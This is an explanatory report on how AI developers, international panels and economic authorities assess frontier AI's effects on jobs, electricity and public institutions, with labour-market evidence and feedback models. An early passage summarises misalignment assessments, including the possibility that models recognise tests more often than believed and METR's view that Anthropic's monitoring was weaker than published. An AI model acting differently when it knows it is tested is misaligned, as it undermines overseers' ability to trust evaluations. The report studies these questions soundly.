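Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The February 2026 report begins by limiting its subject to catastrophic risk. The August report assesses the four risks in the company's policy. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the cybersecurity blog. It also revised its earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons for the worse, after finding an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. It kept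 its "low" rating for automated research, but with less confidence.

About 60 of those pages are on misalignment alone. They set out an argument in eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment will probably do little harm, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. They also cover the argument's limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. All of this addresses the narrow question of whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe or greatly increase the odds of one.

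METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed individual sections of these reports. For its work on the February report, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but it based this more on the limits of the models' abilities than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring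 was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR's judgement that the risk was low does not cover the models' effects on employment or electricity, because Anthropic did not examine them in that section.

In its account of how it responded to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reports that its new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. More computing generally uses more electricity, so stricter oversight could increase demand for power. OpenAI does not report how much electricity the system uses.

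In the same document, OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. It presents this as a way for safeguards to keep up with AI's growing abilities, but doesn't discuss whether people would still learn to do the work themselves, which is the difficulty in the hospital and accounting examples.

The table places the mentions in the main text of three documents on the four-step scale.

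| Document | Employment | Energy | Public institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Fed back, but only for AI researchers | Not found | Named: persuasion needs solutions at a "societal" level |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Fed back, but only for AI researchers | Named as a field of research that AI could speed up, not as electricity demand | Named: sabotage by AI systems that governments use |
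| OpenAI's *Pacing model development* | Named: AI will do most security work | Not found, although OpenAI measures computing cost | Not found |

"Not found" means only that the published text does not mention an effect. A company may have studied it and kept the results private, and METR's October review shows that unpublished material can change an outside expert's judgement.

Anthropic's separate *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, discusses social effects more directly. It assesses progress towards five goals, including stronger democracy, wider prosperity and shared benefits. It reports, for example, that the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. On the scale, that is a measured, beneficial effect on a public institution. A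 fuller assessment would also examine whether the office used the time it saved to check the report more carefully, or simply came to depend on Claude.

### Whether economic findings can affect a release

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. It considers the model's abilities in the Tracked Categories, how those abilities could cause severe harm, the safeguards, and the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees that decision.

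This process can lead to expensive delays in training. After the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. A forecast that Astra would halve the hiring of junior accountants would not have met any threshold in the framework. OpenAI's leaders could still have considered such a forecast, but the published rules did not require them to.

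Anthropic's policy offers a clearer basis for considering economic evidence. Each Risk Report must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the identified risks, and must include any other considerations material to the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release.

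However, Anthropic's policy lets it count a wider range of benefits than risks. Suppose an audit model raises accounting firms' output by €10 billion and costs junior accountants €2 billion in pay (both figures are invented). Anthropic could count the €10 billion as a benefit without subtracting the €2 billion, because the policy requires it to identify only catastrophic risks. Counting the lost pay would better fit the broader aim in the policy's introduction, that the benefits of Anthropic's models should exceed their costs.

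For non-catastrophic harms, Anthropic refers readers to its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do with its models, and to its research on societal impacts. The Usage Policy is unlikely to help with lost jobs, since an accounting firm that stops hiring trainees may be using the model as Anthropic intended. That leaves the research, which the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require anyone to consult before a release.

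The findings may still have an influence through Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The Trust receives the Risk Reports and wrote the closing commentary in the *Public Benefit Report*, so its members see both kinds of evidence and could raise economic concerns before a release. The written rules don't show whether they have ever done so.

### The case for separate assessments

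OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on its most important measures against catastrophe. METR's October review partly supports this reasoning. If 60 pages on misalignment were far from adequate, adding a labour-market forecast to the same report could make the problem worse.

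Anthropic's policy names energy, robotics and weapons development among the fields where automated research could be dangerous. For now, the company's tests cover only AI research, partly because it considers that easier to assess.

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, it argued that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole and that the risk didn't fit its criteria for severe harm. It said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that several safety experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

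The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion but denied that this "gets OpenAI off the hook". This good objection also applies to jobs. If AI replaces junior staff, labour ministries and schools will have to do most of the adapting, but the developer knows before they do what its next model can do. It can warn them or release the model in stages. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 analysis included persuasion three months after OpenAI dropped it, which also shows that a framework for frontier risks can include a partly social harm.

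The hardest argument to answer is about competition. Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It then rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, reasoning that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. The argument is at least as strong for jobs, as the example of the ten audit models illustrates.

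But competition doesn't justify leaving out the combined effect. For catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small. If developers applied the same rule to the audit models, each would report that the industry was on course to cut 50,000 jobs, instead of reporting only its own 1,000. Anthropic could add such an estimate to its next Risk Report without changing its policy.

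## What international panels and public bodies examine

Developers can defend a narrow risk assessment by pointing out that other bodies are better placed to study jobs, electricity and public institutions. International scientific panels, government AI institutes, and economic authorities such as central banks all study some of these effects. The panels have written less about energy since 2025, and they treat the gradual loss of human oversight as speculation. The economic authorities trace financial effects through several steps that the panels leave out, but they mostly stop at the effects on banks and public budgets.

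### How the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, wanted a shared scientific review of AI. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led 96 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. They reviewed existing research and recommended no policies. Their chapter on systemic risks had six sections:

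- the labour market
- the global divide in AI research and development
- market concentration and single points of failure
- the environment
- privacy
- copyright

In the second edition, of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept only the labour market from the first edition's systemic risks and added human autonomy, meaning people's capacity to form their own judgements and act on them. They use "systemic" for risks that result from widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and note that EU law uses the term differently. Electricity demand would fit their definition, but they left it out because the second edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

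Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for this focus. Policymakers most need a careful review where scientific understanding is weakest, and other bodies, including the UN's scientific panel, already consider AI's broader effects. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the topics that the 2025 edition addressed but this one does not.

Limited understanding is a poor reason to leave out electricity use. The 2025 edition included projections of American data-centre use in 2030 that ranged from 270 to 930 terawatt-hours a year. Electricity use also has a clear link to frontier AI. The second edition explains that recent models improved partly because developers let them use more computing power for each answer, and that takes more electricity. The case for leaving out environmental effects therefore depends mainly on whether someone else covers them.

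### What the change removed

The 2025 edition had about eleven pages on the environment. Bengio reported, for example, that data centres used over 20% of Ireland's electricity in 2023. He also named a return effect. The energy needed for each unit of computation was falling by an estimated 26% a year, while the computing power used for training grew about fourfold. If both estimates hold for the same systems, energy use for training still roughly triples each year:

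4 × (1 − 0.26) ≈ 3

Greater efficiency may cause some of that growth by making AI cheaper and more widely available. This is a rebound effect, in which extra use cancels part or all of the saving from an efficiency gain. To model it, an assessor would have to estimate how much of the fourfold growth came from cheaper computing. The 2025 edition has no such estimate, so it names the rebound effect but does not model it.

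The first edition also mentions that shortages of chips and generating capacity could slow AI's growth. The second edition keeps this point, but it presents energy mainly as something that might slow AI progress before 2030, and no longer as something AI might strain. It therefore covers only half of the feedback loop, because it explains that a lack of power could limit AI but not how AI's own demand contributes to the shortage.

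### Weaker skills and weaker oversight

The new section on autonomy contains the return effect that matters most for AI safety. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after they started using it for detection. In discussing gaps in the evidence, they also report an argument by other researchers that people with weaker decision-making skills could become worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors. Over time, this could make institutions less accountable.

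This is the same kind of loop as in the accounting example. Bengio and colleagues call such society-wide effects "highly speculative" and write that researchers have no empirical methods to detect them. Their caution is reasonable, since a three-month decline in one medical skill is weak evidence about tax inspectors or judges. However, like the EU's Code, they give loss of control full treatment although its likelihood is also uncertain, presumably because it could be so severe. If so, it's odd to treat the erosion of oversight as a separate and minor topic, because competent overseers are one of the protections against losing control.

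The measurement problem may also be easier than it looks. The second edition mentions "reliance drills" as a possible remedy, in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. A hospital could plant known errors in the AI's output every year and record how many the doctors catch. Results from a few hundred hospitals would supply evidence that is now missing on the link, though they would not prove that society as a whole was losing its ability to oversee AI.

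Bengio and colleagues discuss the automation of AI research in much more detail than the other feedback loops, and report forecasters' probabilities that it will greatly accelerate progress. OpenAI and Anthropic also examine AI's effect on the work of AI researchers most closely.

### Whether the UN panel covers the rest

The second edition deferred to the UN's scientific panel, which had not yet published an assessment. The panel published its preliminary report five months later. Coordination should not have been difficult, because Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, and two of the second edition's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members.

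The United Nations lists seven domains for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, including economic implications, environmental implications and democracy. The panel's preliminary report (2026) treats these topics much more briefly than the 2025 edition. Its chapter on the economy takes up less than two pages, and the environment shares about three pages with security. Page counts are a crude measure, and the panel plans thematic briefs and a comprehensive report in 2027. It also warns that it has concentrated on some of the most pressing issues and has not tried to cover everything. Still, for at least a year after the second edition, governments that want an international scientific review of AI's energy use may have to rely on one from January 2025.

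The executive summary, probably the part most officials will read, mentions the environment twice in passing and gives no figure for electricity. The panel warns that AI could displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital unless countries invest in skills, infrastructure and labour-market institutions. The summary does not mention rebound in energy use or that the shift in wealth could reduce the tax revenue that pays for such investments.

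The panel comes closer to describing a feedback loop when it discusses democracy. It warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability. It also observes that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models and depend on systems they can't inspect or audit. The summary doesn't connect these two points, but they could form a reinforcing loop in which concentration weakens governments, leaving them less able to limit it.

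Other assessments therefore do cover the broader concerns, as claimed, but so far not in depth. Dividing the work this way also makes feedbacks harder to study, because if one panel studies the control of AI and another studies jobs and electricity, a loop that connects them falls outside the scope of both.

### Government institutes in Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a Societal Resilience team, which studies how people use frontier AI in practice and reports its risk assessments to the government. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team gives priority to risks that current or near-term systems enable, that could cause serious harm, and that it can feasibly track and reduce. It began with four:

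- **Critical overreliance:** people depend too much on AI for important decisions, for example in running energy grids.
- **Emotional dependence:** users form unhealthy attachments to AI systems.
- **Fraud and crime:** criminals use AI for more convincing scams on a larger scale.
- **Financial instability:** AI agents make connected decisions that could lead to a crash.

The team puts the labour market on a second list, of subjects it is interested in monitoring. It mentions energy grids as places where operators might trust AI too much, but doesn't mention the electricity that AI consumes. These priorities make some sense for a small team, since other parts of government already study employment and power supply. Work on overreliance could also produce the evidence about weakening oversight that Bengio and colleagues found lacking.

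AISI's methods are better suited to studying feedbacks than its list of topics is. The team maps which sectors use frontier AI and for which tasks, including unapproved uses, and studies how individual harms could build up into wider crises. It could study accounting firms the same way, recording which audit tasks AI has taken over, then how many trainees the firms hire, and finally whether the remaining staff still catch errors.

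The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance co-led a study for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. In that study, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) sort risks into five areas, from criminal misuse to existential risk. One area, "social cognition and structural risks", includes long-term effects on employment and education, which they believe are already building up. Their executive summary does not mention electricity.

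Qiao and colleagues match the response to the type of harm. They recommend sustained monitoring and early adjustment where effects accumulate slowly and there is more time to intervene. For harm that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want testing before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance. This is more useful than only separating catastrophic risks from all others, but some risks fit both descriptions. The loss of trainee auditors, for example, is slow but also hard to reverse. Assessors who classify it by speed alone will only monitor it, and may discover too late that they needed to adjust early.

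The same study scores 24 countries on 22 indicators of their readiness to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The scores do not measure how AI has affected governments. Since the series is annual, later editions could show whether readiness grows or shrinks as AI spreads, but finding out whether AI caused the change would take further work.

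### What economic authorities trace

Central banks examine whether AI could endanger banks, prices or public finances, and "systemic risk" in their documents usually means a threat to the financial system. Kerbl (2025), in *Good AI, bad for banks?*, compared the assessments of five institutions, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Central Bank (ECB). The risks they raised most often were opaque models, herding (many firms making the same trades), cyberattacks and dependence on a few suppliers. Jobs became a leading concern only when Kerbl considered fast AI progress, where the main danger to banks was bad loans from layoffs and failing firms.

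*AI and systemic risk* (2025), from the scientific committee of the EU's financial risk board (the ESRB), also includes some discussion of labour markets and externalities, the costs that AI's makers and users impose on others.

By November 2026, financial risk had become a larger concern. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations for AI-related firms. If AI adoption disappoints, investors may lower those expectations, and the losses could spread across markets and countries. Competition from cheaper AI models could also lower valuations, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

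The ECB added that circular financing makes real demand for AI hard to judge. In a hypothetical example, a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends $8 billion of it on that company's data centres. The cloud company reports $8 billion in sales, although no outside customer has bought anything. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, had described the same pattern a month earlier. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) said that a market correction could, in a severe case, cascade through these indebted and interlinked companies. The largest data-centre operators' share of new investment-grade bonds had risen from under 1% to 10% in two years.

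These warnings describe part of a feedback loop, and the second International AI Safety Report describes another part. Bengio and colleagues note that if investments of hundreds of billions of dollars don't bring in revenue, companies may sharply cut their spending on larger models, which could limit how far capabilities advance. Put together, the chain is:

AI adoption → (+) developers' earnings → (+) investment → (+) computing power → (+) AI capability → (+) AI adoption

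This loop is self-reinforcing, so it can amplify a fall as well as a rise. The link between adoption and earnings is the least certain, because cheaper models could increase adoption while reducing what developers earn from it. Georgieva adds that alarming incidents with frontier models could damage investors' confidence, so safety failures could also affect the loop.

Developers could account for a fall in investment in their risk assessments. Less investment would probably delay more dangerous models, but a company short of cash might also release its next model before finishing the safety work. An assessment that assumes steady funding would miss both possibilities.

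Georgieva traces the financial effects of AI on jobs one step further than the UN panel's summary. She warns that AI could reduce income from work and erode the tax base just when governments, many of which already have high debts, need money for skills, infrastructure and support for vulnerable people. The second International AI Safety Report suggests unemployment insurance and retraining to make society more resilient to job losses, but its labour-market section does not discuss falling tax revenue, which could make these measures harder to fund.

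Georgieva also advises governments to design taxes that neither favour nor impede automation too much. This suggests a possible feedback, because a government that made up for lost income tax by taxing automation would give firms less reason to replace workers. She lists these points separately and does not estimate the effect. It also isn't certain that tax revenue would fall. She expects AI might add about half a percentage point to annual global growth, which could increase revenue even if wages took a smaller share of income.

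The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, comes closest to a formal model. Its *Annual Economic Report 2026* models an economy in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks and one of two classes of household owns the capital. In this model, what people can afford to buy may limit the gains from automation, however much firms can produce. If weak sales also made further automation less profitable, the loop would balance. This is an economic return effect, and the model is meant to inform interest-rate policy, not the oversight of AI.

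The ECB's review includes a section on how weaker labour demand and higher energy costs may strain vulnerable households, but it attributes the recent energy shock to supply disruptions, not data centres. Optimism about AI has partly offset the damage from the shock. Georgieva, by contrast, cites a forecast that data centres will use 3% of the world's electricity by 2030, more than Japan consumes today. She adds that many countries will need more energy infrastructure before they can adopt AI widely.

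The ECB also published a study by Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that banks that barely use AI can still be exposed to it through the companies they deal with. For instance, a bank might have lent to a translation agency whose customers switch to AI. Weistroffer calls for better data on how firms use AI, which AI safety bodies also need to connect a fall in junior hiring to particular models.

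Economic authorities trace effects of AI on earnings, credit and tax revenue that AI safety bodies mostly omit, but they have less reason to ask how those effects then influence AI. For example, lower tax revenue could leave a government unable to pay the specialists who test frontier models, but a central bank would notice the budget deficit long before the loss of specialists.

The table places the passages discussed here on the four-step scale.

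| Document | Employment | Energy | Public institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2025 edition | Named as a systemic risk | Measured, with rebound named | Named: policymakers have to act on limited evidence |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | Measured; fed back only for AI research | Named as a limit on AI progress | Named, with weaker oversight as a speculative return effect |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, executive summary | Named | Not found; only "environment" is named | Named: weaker democratic accountability |
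| AISI's resilience programme | Named as a subject to monitor | Named only as grids that rely on AI | Named: AI tools overwhelm teachers |
| Qiao and colleagues, executive summary | Named | Not found | Readiness to govern AI measured, but not AI's effect on it |
| ECB's review | Named: weaker labour demand, not clearly due to AI | Named, but as a supply shock | Named: cyberattacks and reliance on a few providers |
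| Georgieva | Measured, with lost tax revenue named | Named, with a forecast not tied to what models can do | Named: less money when needs rise |

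## Labour markets: from automated tasks to wages, training and demand

Payroll records, surveys and job advertisements give a fairly detailed picture of employment since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. American employers have hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of this decline is due to AI, and most of their studies don't examine how it could affect AI in return.

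### From capability to hiring and pay

AI affects jobs through several steps:

AI capability → (+) tasks AI can do → (+) adoption by firms → (+) output per worker → (?) hiring and wages

The last link has a question mark because higher output per worker can create or destroy jobs, depending on how much more customers buy.

GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, measures how well models do tasks from real occupations, which is the first step in this chain. Professionals compare each model's output with a human expert's work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that leading models matched or beat the experts nearly half of the time in 2025. Models have improved greatly since, so that figure is best treated as a minimum. Even a perfect score would only show that a model can complete well-described tasks. An auditor, for example, also has to work out what to ask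 the client and notice when a document is missing.

Anthropic's Economic Index measures how people use the company's model, Claude. Anthropic matches conversations to tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation, and sorts the conversations into automation, where Claude does the task, and augmentation, where Claude helps a person do it. Recent releases, up to April 2026, also cover companies that build Claude into their own software. The index shows which tasks people give to one company's model, but not whether their employers then changed whom they hired.

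AI adoption has been fast but uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% about half a year later. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption by firms was widespread but shallow, mostly paid subscriptions. The executives expected AI to reduce total employment slightly in the near term, with larger companies cutting routine clerical jobs and smaller ones adding technical jobs.

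In most experiments in real workplaces, AI raised productivity on the tasks tested by 15% to 30%, according to a review by Bengio and colleagues. These gains don't translate directly into fewer staff. In a Danish survey reported in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks.

### What exposure scores measure

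Few datasets record which workers use AI, so most employment studies instead use scores of occupational exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could technically perform or assist. One common score, by Eloundou and colleagues, uses ratings produced with GPT-4. It counts a task fully if a model alone could at least halve the time the task takes, and counts it as half if the model would need extra software to do so (Meng and Chen, 2026, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

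Suppose a trainee auditor has ten equally important tasks. A model alone could halve the time for four of them, it would need extra software for three, and it couldn't help much with the other three. (The example is invented.) The score is:

(4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.55

Anthropic's score, based on observed use, counts a task only if AI could do it in theory and people use Claude for it often enough at work. The task gets full weight if Claude does it alone and half weight if Claude assists. Eloundou's score also uses half weight, but for tasks where AI needs more software, so the two scores aren't interchangeable.

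A score of 0.55 does not mean that 55% of trainee auditors will lose their jobs. A task that takes half as long still needs someone to do it, and the firm may never buy the software. The score also does not account for demand for audits. The same caution applies to the estimate, cited by Georgieva, that about 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies are exposed to AI.

Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, found that different exposure measures agree in giving high scores to high-wage jobs. Scores can also predict who uses AI. In *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), a one-standard-deviation increase in a British score raised the predicted probability that a worker used AI by 12 percentage points. That is a good test of the score, but it does not measure job loss.

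Exposure scores rate occupations, so they also don't capture differences by age. A 23-year-old programmer has the same score as a 45-year-old one, but their job prospects have diverged sharply in US data.

### When higher productivity costs jobs

A simple model shows why the same technology can increase employment in one industry and reduce it in another. Suppose an accounting industry's only cost is labour, wages are fixed, and competition forces firms to pass all savings on to customers. Suppose also that AI multiplies each worker's output by a factor *a*.

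1. Each audit needs 1/*a* as much labour, so its cost and price also fall to 1/*a* of their old level.
2. Customers respond according to the price elasticity of demand, η. If η is 0.5, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 0.5%. With a constant η, sales grow by a factor of (1/*a*)^(−η), which equals *a*^η.
3. The number of workers needed is sales divided by output per worker:

change in employment = *a*^η ÷ *a* = *a*^(η−1)

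If each worker produces 25% more (*a* = 1.25), the price of an audit falls by 20%. The table shows the results for three elasticities.

| η | Audits sold | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | No change |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

Companies that buy audits only because the law requires them won't buy many more when the price drops, so the price elasticity of demand (η) for audits is probably low. Software might have a higher η, since many small businesses would order custom programs if they were cheaper.

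The effect on employment depends heavily on how much of the savings firms pass on through lower prices. If they keep half as profit, the price falls by only 10%, and at η = 1.5 employment falls by about 6% instead of rising by 12%. The cost of the AI has a similar effect because it reduces the savings. If wages fell, prices could fall further and firms would keep more staff.

The relation also treats all workers as the same. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that the effects on pay and employment depend on which tasks AI automates. If it automates the easier tasks in a job, the remaining work needs more skill, so pay rises but fewer people have the job. If it automates the expert tasks, more people can do the job, but for less pay.

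The relation also doesn't account for expectations. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* reports that job postings fell more in countries with strict employment protection. It says this is likely because firms hesitate to hire people they may later want to replace but can't easily dismiss. Hiring could therefore fall before AI is able to do the work.

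Two further omissions become serious if AI affects many industries at once. The relation assumes that customers' incomes stay the same, although some customers are workers whose jobs AI affects. It also assumes that every audit still needs some human labour. At η = 1.5, a hundredfold rise in productivity would increase employment tenfold, but if AI did the whole audit, the industry would need no auditors however many audits it sold.

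### The fall in junior hiring

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one level by the other gives the study's main result:

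0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks, according to the Economic Index. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it as a helper.

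Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. They also found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

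In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink analysed millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. Firms highly exposed to AI reduced employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%, according to King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025). Postings for highly exposed occupations fell by 23.4%, and their advertised salaries fell by 6.3%.

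These studies compare jobs that AI could affect, whether or not the employer uses it. Other economists have compared firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't, and reached opposite results. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tracked 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. After adoption, junior employment at these firms fell sharply compared with other firms because hiring slowed, while senior employment barely changed.

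Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including accountants and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who had adopted chatbots had fared the same as those who had not, and the estimates rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations did fall, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline.

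Part of this disagreement may come from different definitions of adoption. A firm that advertises for specialists to build AI into its operations is probably changing more than one that tells its staff to try a chatbot. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks on their own. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can miss effects that both groups share. For example, an accounting firm without AI may stop hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon.

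### Remote work and other explanations

The most serious challenge to the AI explanation concerns working from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the US, UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Jobs that people can do from home are largely the same jobs that AI can help with. Rankings of jobs on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, and software developers and management consultants are near the top of both.

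Remote work could reduce junior hiring because beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when their colleagues are elsewhere. Lambert and Schindler found that a large increase in exposure to either AI or remote work, analysed separately, predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they put both in the same model, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

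Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap persists when they control for remote work, and that remote work doesn't explain why the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate. The gap also kept widening into mid-2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI on labour markets.

Meng and Chen used US public data to compare the recent decline with earlier downturns. They measured how much young workers' employment in exposed industries fell relative to older workers' and relative to other industries. The relative fall was about 16% by the end of 2025, compared with about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession, before generative AI existed. In those recessions, however, exposed industries also shed older workers, which has not clearly happened this time. In a second data source, a household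 survey, the result almost disappears when the data are aggregated differently.

Bank Underground's *Canaries in the column?* (2026) lists more ordinary causes than AI for the fall in British vacancies, including overhiring during the pandemic. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and total US employment, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that claims of harm to particular groups of workers are premature.

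AI probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring, though nobody has reliably estimated how much. The gap has kept growing and follows the pattern of automated tasks. Meng and Chen call for employer records of recruitment and departures, linked to AI use measured before each decision. Denmark's linked survey shows how researchers could connect such data to official records.

### A model in which AI does every task

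Current hiring data cannot show what would happen if AI could do almost all work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which models this case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task humans can.

Korinek and Suh model all work as very small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine would need to do them. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain level, and that level rises steadily. The economy needs all kinds of task, so more of one doesn't fully make up for a shortage of another.

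At first, automation raises wages. Machines do the easy tasks cheaply, human work becomes the bottleneck, and employers pay more for it. Past a certain point, too few human tasks remain to occupy everyone, so surplus workers have to compete with machines at tasks machines can already do. Wages then fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work, which can happen before automation is complete. Investment in machines raises wages, because more machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Wages therefore depend on whether automation advances faster than investment.

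Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- **Business as usual:** some tasks always remain too hard for machines, and wages rise indefinitely.
- **Full automation within 20 years:** wages grow at first and then collapse.
- **Full automation within five years:** the collapse comes sooner.
- **A burst of automation:** AI quickly takes over many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover as investment catches up.

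The UN panel reports that, in a full-automation scenario, output rises roughly tenfold while labour's share of income falls from around 60% towards zero. Korinek and Suh's introduction instead describes growth ten times as fast as under business as usual. That is a different claim, since an economy growing at 20% a year instead of 2% would take almost 13 years to become ten times larger.

The usual reply to concerns about automation is that technology creates new work. The UN panel notes that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. There are early signs that AI is creating new work too. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, compared with 8% of users at other workplaces. Some of these tasks involved checking AI output or writing rules for using AI.

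Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs combine old abilities in new ways. Writing prompts for AI, for example, means deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the response and judging whether it is good enough. People could do all of that before chatbots existed. If AI can do each of these tasks, it can also do the new job.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether there will be enough tasks that only people can do. As long as there are, history supports the optimists. But no machine between 1940 and 2018 could do nearly everything a person can, so the record from that period provides little evidence about full automation. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for humans. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these jobs could keep wages rising even when full automation is technically possible.

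In the basic version of the model, AI's abilities improve at a fixed rate regardless of wages, so the model projects AI's effect on labour but not how that effect changes AI progress. An extension in which machines also do research includes feedback, and growth can then accelerate without limit.

### Lost income and weaker demand

If automation reduced pay across the economy, people would buy less, and firms might have less reason to expand or automate:

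automation → (−) wage income → (+) consumer spending → (+) sales → (+) investment in automation

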